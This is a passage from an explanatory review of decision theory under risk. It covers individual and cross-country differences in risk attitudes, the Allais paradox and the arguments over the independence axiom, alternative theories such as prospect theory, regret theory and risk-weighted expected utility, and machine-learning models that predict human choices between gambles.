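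A second analysis by Peterson and colleagues partly supports this suspicion. They first fitted each model to the combined answers to 10,000 other problems, and then adjusted it to each person. The models then predicted at least about as well as before, and a smaller set of them predicted most people best. Some of the original variety probably came from having too little data on each person.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that noise may have affected the ranking. They reply that if noise were the whole explanation, the leading models should be very similar, whereas regret theory and prospect theory are quite different. But theories with different formulas can predict many of the same choices. For example, Joe and Kate both take the sure $45, Joe because of his utilities and Kate because of her weights. It would be better to fit the models repeatedly to different parts of each person's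 choices, as Peterson and colleagues recommend for future work. If the same model comes out best for the same person much more than 11% of the time, luck is not the explanation.

Different models may also fit different people best because none of the models has the right form. *A Foraging-Theory-Based Model Captures the Spectrum of Human Behavioral Diversity* (2025), a preprint with data from 1,000 participants, gives an example from sequential decisions. Most models of these decisions assume that people compare the values of all the options. The preprint reports that people instead compare an option with a threshold, as an animal might when deciding whether to leave a patch of food. Models that compared values could reproduce only part of the range of behaviour, and they made people look more alike than they were. One threshold model with varying parameters described the differences better.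 The participants were not choosing between gambles with stated odds, but a similar finding about risk would mean that some people who seem to follow different theories actually follow the same theory with different parameters.

### Differences between countries

Most of these experiments used students in rich countries. l'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries, adjusting the payoffs for local prices. For each gamble, participants chose between playing it and taking each of a series of sure amounts, which showed what the gamble was worth to them.

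l'Haridon and Vieider fitted prospect theory to everyone and let the parameters vary. Two of these describe how people weight the chance of a gain. One is sensitivity, which is 1 if the weights respond to changes in probability as expected utility requires, and lower if people distinguish too little between middling probabilities. The other is pessimism, which lowers the weights overall. Sensitivity was below 0.9 in every country. The worldwide estimates imply that a typical student valued a one-in-eight chance of €20 at about €4.90, although its average payment is €2.50. She valued a seven-in-eight chance at about €15.30, less than its average of €17.50.

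Students in poorer countries were on average more willing to take risks. Students in Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam were much less pessimistic about gains than students in the United States. This is surprising because, within a country, people with higher incomes are usually more willing to take risks. A representative sample of rural Ethiopians had similar attitudes to the Ethiopian students, so the result doesn't seem to be due to students in poor countries being unusually rich.

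Under expected utility, some of these differences could count as differences in taste. L'Haridon and Vieider assume in their main analysis that utility is proportional to money, so any departure from risk neutrality has to appear in the probability weights. If Joe values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, they would classify him as pessimistic even if he doesn't distort probabilities. But his sensitivity would still be 1 for gambles that pay either a prize or nothing. Low sensitivity is therefore better evidence against expected utility than pessimism is. L'Haridon and Vieider also checked their results with utility functions that can curve.

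Probability weighting varied more within countries than between them. Nationality accounted for 13% of the variation in pessimism about gains and a little over 30% of the variation in sensitivity. Adding gender, age, height, grades and field of study explained little more, so finding out how a particular student weighted probabilities would still require observing her choices.

In the fitted distribution, 82% of participants had a sensitivity to gains below 1, and 12% had one between 0.9 and 1.1. This resembles the split that Bruhin and colleagues found, but here the people who take probabilities nearly at face value are part of a continuous range. The same broad pattern can therefore appear either as two types of people or as one theory whose parameters vary from person to person.

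### Does a person keep the same type?

Knowing a person's type is more useful if she will still belong to it next month, or in a different kind of decision. Classifying her with a probability close to 1 doesn't establish that she will, because the probability only measures how much better one theory fits the choices she has already made. Santos-Pinto and colleagues, and l'Haridon and Vieider, each tested their participants in a single session, so they could not see whether the participants' attitudes to risk lasted.

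Hey and Orme asked their questions on two occasions. Conte and colleagues treat changes in one person's answers to the same question as a third source of variation, in addition to differences in theory and in parameters. If an economist ignores these changes, someone who was more cautious than usual on the day of the experiment may look like a different type of person.

Some evidence suggests that people don't follow one theory in every task. Harrison and Rutström cite a review by the economist Chris Starmer, who found that people come closer to expected utility when every prize has some chance of occurring in each gamble than when some prizes are impossible. In the 2024 valuations, too, a person's departure from expected utility at one probability was a poor predictor of her departure at most others.

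Types can be stable in other areas, such as how people share money. The economist Ernst Fehr and his co-authors studied this with a mixture model and found three types. Two were altruistic to different degrees, and one disliked having less than others. People kept their types over time. In related work by Fehr, Epper and another co-author, a model with three stable types predicted new choices as well as a model that treated everyone as different, and much better than a model that treated everyone as the same.

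This finding can't simply be carried over to risk, because caring about other people's money differs from weighting probabilities. To get a comparable result, researchers would need to sort the same people into types twice, using different gambles the second time. If many people changed type, finding the theory that best fits each person would not help much in predicting her next decision, and the theory would also have to predict when people switch.

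## When people violate the axioms, are the people mistaken or is the theory?

Suppose a woman prefers A and D in the common ratio problem, and still does a month later. No utilities fit her choices, so expected utility theory misdescribes her. The theory could still be right as a norm, because she may be making the same mistake each time. But we need a reason to call it a mistake other than that the theory forbids it. The best-known arguments are that people who violate the axioms will lose money or fail to carry out their own plans.

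### Cyclic preferences and the money pump

The traveller in the earlier money pump prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Suppose she will pay $10 for each swap and starts with a ticket to Amsterdam and $100.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amsterdam and $10 | Bangkok | $90 |
| 2 | Bangkok and $10 | Cardiff | $80 |
| 3 | Cardiff and $10 | Amsterdam | $70 |

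She preferred what she got to what she gave up in every trade, but she now has her original ticket and $30 less. After two more rounds she would have $10 left.

One reply is that she would foresee this if she were what philosophers call a sophisticated chooser, someone who predicts her own later choices and takes them into account. Suppose she knows about all three offers and knows that refusing one ends the trading. At the third trade she would swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, so accepting the second trade means ending up in Amsterdam. She prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, so she will refuse the second trade. She pays $10 once and gets a holiday she prefers to the one she had.

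But a dealer can exploit her foresight with different offers. Suppose she starts with the Cardiff ticket. The dealer first offers to go away for $10. If she refuses, he will offer a free swap of Cardiff for Bangkok, and if she refuses that, a free swap of Cardiff for Amsterdam. She knows she would accept the last offer, so refusing the second means going to Amsterdam. She prefers Bangkok, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first offer therefore means going to Bangkok, and she would rather pay $10 and go to Cardiff. She pays to keep a ticket that she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

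A resolute chooser makes a plan and carries it out even if she would prefer something else when the time comes. If she planned to refuse every offer, she would keep her ticket and her money. But it is hard to explain why she should turn down Amsterdam at the last offer, when she prefers it to Cardiff and has nothing more to gain from the plan.

People with cyclic preferences lose money only if somebody makes them the right offers, and most people could go their whole lives without that happening. Their more basic problem is that they can't say which holiday is best, because whichever one they choose, they would prefer another. Few people defend such preferences. In *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) find it hard to imagine a serious businessperson who rejects transitivity. They add that a manager whose decision turned out badly would not want to tell her superiors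 that her reasoning had gone round in circles.

### Plans that people abandon

The woman who prefers A and D doesn't have cyclic preferences, so her critics need a different argument. A is $3,000 for certain, B is an 80% chance of $4,000, C is a 25% chance of $3,000 and D is a 20% chance of $4,000. Suppose she has a 75% chance of getting nothing and otherwise gets to choose between A and B. Planning to take A gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, which is C, and planning to take B gives her a 20% chance of $4,000, which is D. She prefers D, so she plans to take B. But if she gets to choose, she will prefer A and abandon her plan, although nothing has happened that she hadn't allowed for.

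A dealer can charge her for this twice. Suppose she holds a voucher that will give her A if she gets to the second stage. Since she prefers D to C, she pays $10 to exchange it for a voucher for B. If she then reaches the second stage, she pays another $10 to change back and ends up with $2,980, which is $20 less than if she had kept the first voucher. If she doesn't reach it, she loses $10. A dealer can't do this to someone who maximises expected utility, because if she prefers A to B, she also prefers C to D.

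If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would change back, so she doesn't buy the first exchange. The dealer gets nothing, but she is left with C when she would rather have D. To get D, she would have to bind herself in advance, and she would be willing to pay to do so. If she is resolute, she takes B when the time comes and so gets D without paying anyone.

Being resolute in this way is reasonable only if a risk that is already over can still matter. Mongin (2018) recounts in *The Allais Paradox* that Paul Samuelson put forward an early version of the argument against her at the 1952 Paris conference. Samuelson argued that if two gambles differ only when some event happens, a preference between them should depend only on what they offer when it happens. Allais replied that this amounts to judging the gambles after part of the uncertainty has gone, while the person has to judge all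 the chances together beforehand.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina developed a similar reply. Independence follows from a set of principles about sequences of choices, and he argued that not all of them are sound. For example, the parent who tosses a coin for the sweet does not toss again after it picks the elder child, because the younger child has already had a chance. Similarly, someone who has just escaped a 75% risk of getting nothing might have reason to choose differently between A and B from someone who never faced that risk.

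This is less convincing for money than for fairness. The younger child's earlier chance is a good reason not to toss the coin again, but it is harder to see why a past risk should make a sure $3,000 less attractive. Still, the argument about plans relies on the premise that risks a person no longer faces are irrelevant, and someone who rejects independence can reject that premise too.

### Savage's second thoughts and Allais's defence

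When Allais gave Savage some choices of this kind in Paris, Savage's own answers violated the theory he was there to defend. He later explained why he changed his mind about Allais's main problem. Imagine 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn. With the prizes used earlier (Savage's were smaller), the options are

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
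| B′ | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B′, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore them, the two choices are identical. Savage first chose A and D. After thinking about the tickets, he kept A but switched from D to C, and he regarded his original answer as an error.

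In 1972 Ole Hagen objected that the tickets could be arranged differently. If D pays $5 million on tickets 91 to 100 instead, its odds stay the same, but the two choices are no longer identical once the tickets that pay the same are removed. But a person who cares only about the chances of each prize should find both arrangements of D equally good, so if she accepts Savage's reasoning for one, she has to accept its conclusion for the other. The better way to resist Savage is to deny that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant.

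Allais did deny it. According to Mongin, economists later treated the paradox as evidence about how people behave, but Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person may behave. Most of his opponents in Paris had conceded that expected utility fails as a description, so he hardly needed to show it. Samuelson himself called the theory "rather insignificant" for explaining real behaviour. Allais required only that a rational person rank her options consistently, use known probabilities and never pick a dominated gamble. Choosing A and D meets all three conditions.

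He also gave two positive reasons for choosing A and D. A very prudent person may value certainty for its own sake, which favours A but gives no reason to prefer either C or D. Chances may also complement one another, so that the value a person places on an 11% chance of $1 million depends on whether the other 89% brings $1 million or nothing.

An example from another participant, the French economic engineer Georges Morlat, shows that certainty isn't essential. The first choice is between

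- a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs
- a 2% chance of the guillotine, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs

Many of the people Morlat asked chose the first option. In the second choice, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs becomes a 48% chance of the guillotine in both options, so the risk of death is now 49% or 50%. The same people then took the million. They thought the two risks were practically equal, so they might as well be rich if they survived. This pair of answers violates expected utility theory, because both options changed in the same way.

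Mongin argues that Allais's reasons show that people can rationally violate the theory, but not that obeying it would be irrational. Consistency neither requires nor forbids giving extra weight to certainty, just as it neither requires nor forbids enjoying each extra dollar less than the last. Mongin also finds hints in Allais of a stronger claim, that a rational person must sometimes violate the theory. This could be true of someone who follows a general rule she is prepared to defend, if that rule fits only choosing A and D together.

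### A norm that leaves attitudes to risk open

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility turns the more modest of these conclusions into a theory. The earlier formula covered gambles with a single prize. When there are several, the theory starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting it. Suppose that the outcomes x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ. In a form equivalent to the one given by Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, the value of a gamble is

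REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

As before, r turns each probability into a weight. It has to rise continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

We can apply this to Allais's problem. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and let r(p) = p², so that the person gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability. B′ offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so

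REU(A) = 1

REU(B′) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

REU(C) = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

REU(D) = 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

She takes A and D. With the same utilities, expected utility gives B′ a value of 0.89 + 0.2 = 1.09, which is higher than A's. She turns down B′ because the formula subtracts almost 0.02 from its value for the 1% chance of nothing, about twice what expected utility would subtract.

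Neth's example of Alice and Bob shows how hard it can be to tell an attitude to risk from a mistake. Both know that a coin is fair and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and Bob will pay only 10 cents. If we assume that Bob maximises expected utility, we must infer that he thinks heads has a 10% chance, which would be a mistake. In Buchak's theory, he may be right about the coin but have a risk function r that gives a 50% chance of winning a weight of only 0.1, so r(0.5) = 0.1.

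Neth uses the theory to describe and interpret people, and leaves open whether it is the right norm. Anyone who defends it as a norm has to answer the argument about plans, because a person whose weights differ from the probabilities violates independence in some choices. Such a person must either be resolute or accept that she will sometimes pay to limit her later choices. People who reject independence have to decide whether the freedom to weigh risks in their own way is worth accepting one of these consequences.

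Some critics object to more than the independence axiom. In *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*, Schwartz describes a trip to the beach worth 100 in the sun and 10 in the rain. With an 80% chance of sun, its expected utility is 82. But someone first had to decide which options to compare, what mattered about them and how to put numbers on it. Schwartz and the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei argue that good thinking consists mostly of these judgments, and that the theory doesn't help with them. This is a good reason to doubt that obeying the axioms is enough for a good decision, but it doesn't show that violating them is ever a good idea.

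### Asking people to reconsider

In 2010 Itzhak Gilboa suggested that we settle such questions by explaining to the person who made the choice how it conflicts with the theory. The choice was irrational for her if she then regrets it, and rational if she doesn't. By this test the same choices were irrational for Savage, who regretted them, and rational for Allais, who didn't. Gilboa accepts the awkward consequence that someone who keeps to her choices only because she didn't understand the explanation also counts as rational.

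Gilboa and colleagues explain why frequent violations alone don't refute a norm. A norm is meant to change what people do, so one that only described their behavior would be useless to them. But Gilboa and colleagues also say that people must be able to follow the norm. On this view, it counts against the theory if people understand it and still don't want to follow it.

Psychologists began to test this in the 1960s. Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people problems like Allais's, showed them written arguments for different answers and then interviewed them. By the end more of them agreed with the theory, but they may have been deferring to the interviewer. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Before it, each person read an argument against the answers she had given, whether these followed Savage or Allais. In the second round, 17 of 29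 people made Allais's choices.

Slovic and Tversky also gave the arguments to a different group, who rated them before making any choices. Mongin reports that their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly favoured expected utility. So people may follow the theory without finding the argument for it convincing. Similarly, in MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson's 1979 study, ten of the 19 participants made choices entirely consistent with the theory in common consequence problems, but on average they gave its rules lower marks than a rule that favours certainty.

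These experiments were small, and Slovic and Tversky's used imaginary money. A later experiment repeated their test with 147 people and real payments. Before reading the arguments, 87 people satisfied the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it, with about equal numbers in each direction. Afterwards the totals were almost the same, 86 and 61, but 50 of the 61 violations now followed Allais's pattern. His argument persuaded 31 of the 87 people who read it (36%), and Savage's persuaded 32 of 60 (53%). But half of those 32 had been violating the principle in the opposite direction to Allais's, so only 16 people gave up Allais's pattern to follow Savage, while 31 did the reverse. The experimenters concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, although more people had read it. Some people would probably have switched without reading anything, as the Zurich students often did when given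 the same choice again.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got results more favourable to the theory in 2022. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between gambles, and finally showed them where their choices broke the rules they had picked. Most participants (83%) wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, but three quarters of them then violated it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who had violated it changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and the other half did neither.

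Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mostly errors. Twice as many people kept the rule and changed their choices as gave up the rule and kept their choices, which supports this conclusion. But people may agree to a general rule because it sounds sensible and they haven't seen what it implies. Slovic and Tversky's participants saw an argument about the specific choices they had made, and many rejected it. If someone accepts a rule in general but rejects it in a particular case, we can't assume that the general judgement is the right one.

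### Three ways to look for mistakes

The same question matters for policy, because if people who avoid risk are making a mistake, a government might be justified in nudging them to take more of it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, warn that the risky choices economists usually study may reflect mistakes rather than preferences. They confront participants with their first choices to distinguish mistakes from preferences.

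Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three other methods. They call a person's choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew her aims and could calculate perfectly would choose differently for her. The term covers more than mistakes, since a sensible shortcut that saves effort may still lead to an improvable choice.

In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was always $1 above or $1 below the gamble's average payment, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. With an 80% chance of $30, for example, the sure amount was $25 or $23. In other rounds, the chances of getting either amount were cut to a fifth of their original values, as in the common ratio problem. People took the sure amount about three quarters of the time,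 and they took the safer option less often when the chances were lower.

The first method is to check whether people understand their options. Participants had to write the odds and prizes in a table before choosing, and they got 11% of these tables wrong. The second is to have participants rate their confidence in each choice on a scale from 0 to 100. The third is to test whether the same pattern appears in tasks where it could only be an error. In these tasks every ticket paid the same amount, but participants had to calculate it, for example as 0.8 × $30. Anyone who took a sure $23 instead of this $24 made a mistake.

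The table gives the common ratio effect in each comparison, measured as the fall in the share choosing the safer option, in percentage points.

| Method | Comparison | Common ratio effect | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct tables / incorrect tables | 15 / 8 | The effect is not due to misunderstanding |
| Confidence | 50 or above / below 50 | 19 / −15 | People who lack the effect are choosing badly |
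| Matching errors | Risky tasks / riskless tasks | 17 / 14 | The effect is an error |

The methods disagree in the same way about avoiding risk. In another experiment, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they were less than fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices they asked about, one of the top reasons was that the chosen option was risky. A person can be right to take a gamble and still doubt that she will win, so this reason is not a sign of a bad decision. Only 22% of cases had a top reason suggesting that the person could have chosen better.

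The matching errors came mainly from people who thought that the riskless tasks involved risk. When the instructions emphasised that there was no risk in them, or when people filled in the tables first, the pattern became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed as strong in the risky ones. Checking people's understanding works best, but it missed about a quarter of the plain mistakes in the riskless tasks.

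These results make it unlikely that the common ratio effect comes mostly from confusion about the odds or prizes. But a person can understand both gambles perfectly without noticing that her two choices conflict, and none of the three methods tests whether she would mind the conflict if she noticed it. Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that any evidence could show that someone who understands her options and picks the best by her own criteria should have had different criteria. If she chooses A and D for Allais's reasons, a critic has to rely on arguments such as the one about plans to show that she is mistaken.

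### Do better reasoners follow the axioms?

We could also look at who obeys the theory. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, used Slovic and Tversky's principle that the better people understand a norm, the more they tend to follow it. They tested whether people with higher cognitive ability and more reflective habits were more likely to choose as the norms prescribe, and they also gave people arguments for and against the normative choices. If abler people follow an axiom more often, and others accept it after hearing both sides, the principle suggests that the axiom is right and that those who break it haven't fully understood it.

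In the Dutch and American panels described earlier, people with higher cognitive ability came closer to expected utility. But this may have little to do with independence. Most of the departures in the student budget experiment came from inconsistent rankings and dominated choices, which Allais also thought irrational. If abler people make fewer of these slips, they will come closer to Buchak's theory as well. To support independence in particular, we would need to find that, among people who avoid these slips, the abler ones are less likely to choose A with D.

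Even that would not settle whether the people or the theory is mistaken. Abler people are more likely to have studied probability and to have been taught that they should multiply each payment by its probability and add the results. They may also use averages as a shortcut. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a person who dislikes risk might find it easier to calculate a gamble's average payment than to work out how much the risk bothers her. In that case, the choice that fits the theory is the one that could be improved.

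The argument from ability can also count against expected utility. In 1952 Allais sent his questions to people he considered especially rational, many of them decision theorists, and to members of his seminar in Paris. In the roughly 100 replies he analysed, 46% of the answers to the main problem violated expected utility. Mongin criticises him for treating professional reputation and exam results as evidence of rationality. The same criticism applies to anyone who uses a test of cognitive ability to decide which axioms are correct.

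### If informed people still disagree

Some people, then, understand the argument for independence and reject it, while others accept it and correct their choices. This doesn't prove that both are right, since two people can also disagree about a sum after checking it carefully, and at least one of them is wrong. But we can check a sum without asking what either person wants. The closest thing to such a check for independence is the dealer with the vouchers, who makes money only from people who neither foresee their later choices nor stick to their plans.

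If expected utility is the only correct norm, everyone who knowingly prefers A and D is mistaken, however many of them there are and however long they have thought about it. The argument from heterogeneity then does not count against the norm, and only shows that we need a different theory to describe people. An adviser could tell such a person that her choices conflict, but she would have to decide for herself which one to change, as Savage did, because A with C and B with D are both acceptable.

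If there are several permissible attitudes to risk, a person who violates the independence axiom may be making no mistake. An adviser would have to learn how much weight she gives to different chances before recommending anything. He could still warn her that she may be tempted to abandon her plans, and help her bind herself to them if she wants. A government could not justify pushing her to follow the axiom by claiming to correct an error that she would recognise. The case for leaving her alone is stronger when she violates independence than when she violates transitivity or dominance, because people who have thought carefully about those two axioms seldom defend breaking them.

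A more permissive norm would describe people who share Allais's view more accurately, but many choices would still count as mistakes. Every student in the budget experiment violated even Buchak's theory, since none of them satisfied both ordering and dominance perfectly.

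## How well can a descriptive model predict a diverse population?

A descriptive model doesn't have to be defensible as a standard of rational choice, so it can include any habit that improves its predictions. In *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000), Starmer noted that economists had proposed well over ten alternatives to expected utility.

### Cumulative prospect theory

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) introduced cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern form of prospect theory. It differs from expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also multiply these values by decision weights instead of probabilities.

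The value of gaining or losing money is

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss

When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the last. The number λ measures loss aversion, the extra importance of losses. Another function turns probabilities into weights:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, δ replaces γ. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α, β, λ, γ and δ for each of 25 graduate students. The medians were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With the median γ, a 10% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.19 and an 80% chance has 0.61.

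Suppose someone with the median parameters is offered a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $100, a 50% chance of winning $20 and a 40% chance of losing $20. The weight of a gain is the weight for doing at least that well minus the weight for doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst outcome.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 10% | 57.5 | w(0.1) = 0.186 | 10.7 |
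| Win $20 | 50% | 14.0 | w(0.6) − w(0.1) = 0.288 | 4.0 |
| Lose $20 | 40% | −31.4 | w(0.4) = 0.392 | −12.3 |

The total is 2.4. Not playing is worth 0, so she plays. If the possible loss were $30, the total would be −2.8 and she would refuse, although the gamble would still pay $8 on average.

The weights depend on rank because the 1979 version, which weighted each probability separately, could favour dominated gambles. With the same parameters, it would value a 10% chance of $100 at 10.7. But it would value a worse gamble, with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, at 15.1, because two 5% chances together get more weight than one 10% chance. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people discard obviously worse gambles before evaluating the rest, an assumption the 1992 version doesn't need.

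The 25 students compared each of 56 gambles with a series of sure amounts, and 22 of them showed the same fourfold pattern. They took risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided risks when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. One of the other three students did the opposite with small probabilities. With its median parameters, the theory predicts a value of $77 for a 95% chance of $100, close to the students' median answer of $78. It is less accurate for a 5% chance of $100, where it predicts $10 and the median answer was $14.

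Although the students shared a general pattern, they differed a great deal. When they valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged 0.55. The average correlations between different types of gamble, such as likely gains and likely losses, were much lower, from −0.23 to 0.17. Someone unusually cautious about one type was therefore not reliably cautious about another, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there was no general trait of risk aversion. A model with the median parameters can describe the typical answer well and still be wrong about most individuals.

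### Two other explanations of the same choices

In the standard common ratio problem, A is $3,000 for certain, B is an 80% chance of $4,000, C is a 25% chance of $3,000 and D is a 20% chance of $4,000. If $4,000 has a value of 1, the median parameters give $3,000 a value of 0.776 and a 25% chance a weight of 0.291. A is then worth 0.776 and B 0.607, while C is worth 0.291 × 0.776 = 0.226 and D 0.261. Prospect theory therefore predicts that people choose A over B and D over C.

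Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, makes the same prediction for a different reason. It assumes that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option. Someone prefers one option to another when

p₁Q(u(a₁) − u(b₁)) + p₂Q(u(a₂) − u(b₂)) + … > 0

Here a₁ and b₁ are what the two options pay in state 1, which has probability p₁. The function Q gives large differences disproportionately more weight. Suppose utility equals money in thousands of dollars, and Q squares each difference but keeps its sign. A beats B by 3 in 20% of cases, which contributes 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 in A's favor. B beats A by 1 in the other 80%, which contributes 0.8 in B's favor, so she takes A.

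Her choice between C and D depends on how the prizes are drawn. If each gamble has its own draw, D wins alone 15% of the time, C wins alone 20% of the time, and both win 5% of the time. D's advantages add up to 0.15 × 16 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.45 and C's to 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so she takes D. If a single draw from 100 tickets decides both gambles, with C winning on tickets 1 to 25 and D on tickets 1 to 20, then D beats C by 1 on 20 tickets and C beats D by 3 on 5 tickets. The totals are 0.2 for D and 0.45 for C, so she takes C. Prospect theory predicts the same choice under both ways of drawing the prizes.

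Tversky and Kahneman tested regret theory by making both options depend on the same event. They offered 98 Stanford students either a sure $10 or a bet on a football game that paid $10 if Stanford failed to win, $30 if it won by 10 points or fewer, and nothing if it won by more. The second choice was the same, except that both options paid nothing if Stanford failed to win. Regret theory and expected utility both imply that this change shouldn't affect which option people choose. But 64% chose the first option in the first choice, and only 34% chose it in the second. Because the majority preference switched, the result also passes the strong test described earlier. Among 156 money managers who faced similar bets on the Dow Jones index, 53% made the combination of choices that both theories rule out. So regret can't be the whole explanation of Allais's pattern.

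Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a model in 2006, the priority heuristic, in which people don't weigh values against probabilities at all. For gambles with two possible gains, it has three steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the option with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option whose worst outcome is less likely.
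3. Otherwise, take the option with the larger best prize.

The worst outcome is $3,000 for A and nothing for B, so the heuristic picks A at the first step. The worst outcome is nothing for both C and D, with probabilities of 75% and 80%. These probabilities are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic picks D for its larger prize. It therefore also predicts A and D.

The earlier choices between $45 and $100 distinguish the heuristic from prospect theory. A 20% chance of $45 leaves someone with nothing 80% of the time, and a 10% chance of $100 does so 90% of the time. That difference is just large enough to settle the choice at the second step, so the heuristic predicts that people will take the 20% chance of $45. Prospect theory with the median parameters predicts the opposite, because it gives the chance of $100 a value of 0.186 and the chance of $45 a value of 0.129.

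Such shortcuts may suit people with little time to think, but fixed cut-offs can lead to absurd predictions. For example, the priority heuristic predicts that a person would take a sure $12 over a 99% chance of $100. Its inventors meant it for harder choices between gambles with similar average payments, so anyone who wants to predict all of a person's choices needs a second model for the easy ones and a way to tell which model applies.

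### Learning a model from data

Another way to find a descriptive model is machine learning, in which a program adjusts a very flexible formula until it fits a large set of human choices. This didn't work well at first. The organisers of a 2015 prediction competition supplied a baseline model called BEAST, which combines average payments with simulated draws from the gambles. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) report in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* that variants of BEAST took the first 13 of 25 places. Their own model, which combined machine learning with behavioural theory, came 14th, ahead of every learning method that ignored the theory.

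*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019) argues that a shortage of data held flexible methods back, because human choices are noisy and these methods need many examples to separate patterns from noise. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that fairly generic methods did beat the psychological theories in a later competition, which provided 210 pairs of gambles to learn from.

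For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They used neural networks, which are adjustable formulas with many parameters, to fill in the parts a theory leaves open. These were the utility function in expected utility, and the value function and the probability weights in prospect theory. They also trained an unconstrained network, which could use the prizes and probabilities in any way that improved its predictions. Each model was trained on about 9,000 problems and tested on the rest.

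| Model | What training could adjust | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The value function and the weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of Theories | Two of each, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Everything | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network predicts the majority's choice only 3.4 percentage points more often than expected utility does. But this measure ignores the size of the majority, so a model that predicts a 55% majority gets full credit even if the actual majority was 90%.

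None of 21 other published theories predicted better than prospect theory. The largest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which expected utility and prospect theory don't allow. The unconstrained network can do this, but it is hard to learn anything about people from its thousands of parameters. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked at where the network beat the simpler models and built the Mixture of Theories to match those improvements in a form people can understand.

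The Mixture of Theories has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities nearly unchanged and one that gives small probabilities extra weight. Its value for a gamble is

V = the sum over outcomes of [m × u₁(x) + (1 − m) × u₂(x)] × [n × w₁(p) + (1 − n) × w₂(p)]

Two small networks compute m and n, each between 0 and 1, from both gambles. When one gamble dominates the other, the model skips the formula and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one.

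For example, suppose u₁ equals the number of dollars, u₂ counts losses double, and both weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged. An even chance of winning $30 or losing $20 is then worth 5 under u₁ and −5 under u₂. The gamble is worth 2 if m is 0.7, but −2 if a different alternative lowers m to 0.3.

This model changes its formula from problem to problem but makes the same prediction for everyone, so despite its name, it is not a mixture of different types of people like the finite mixture models. Some evidence suggests that the problem matters more than the person. In *The Anatomy of Risky Choice*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff asked 86 people to explain each of 20 risky choices, and used a language model to sort the explanations into nearly 50 possible reasons. The reasons varied systematically between problems but less between people. A simple model based on these reasons matched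 about 92% of new choices. However, people gave their reasons after they had chosen, so this figure doesn't measure how well anyone could have predicted the choices beforehand.

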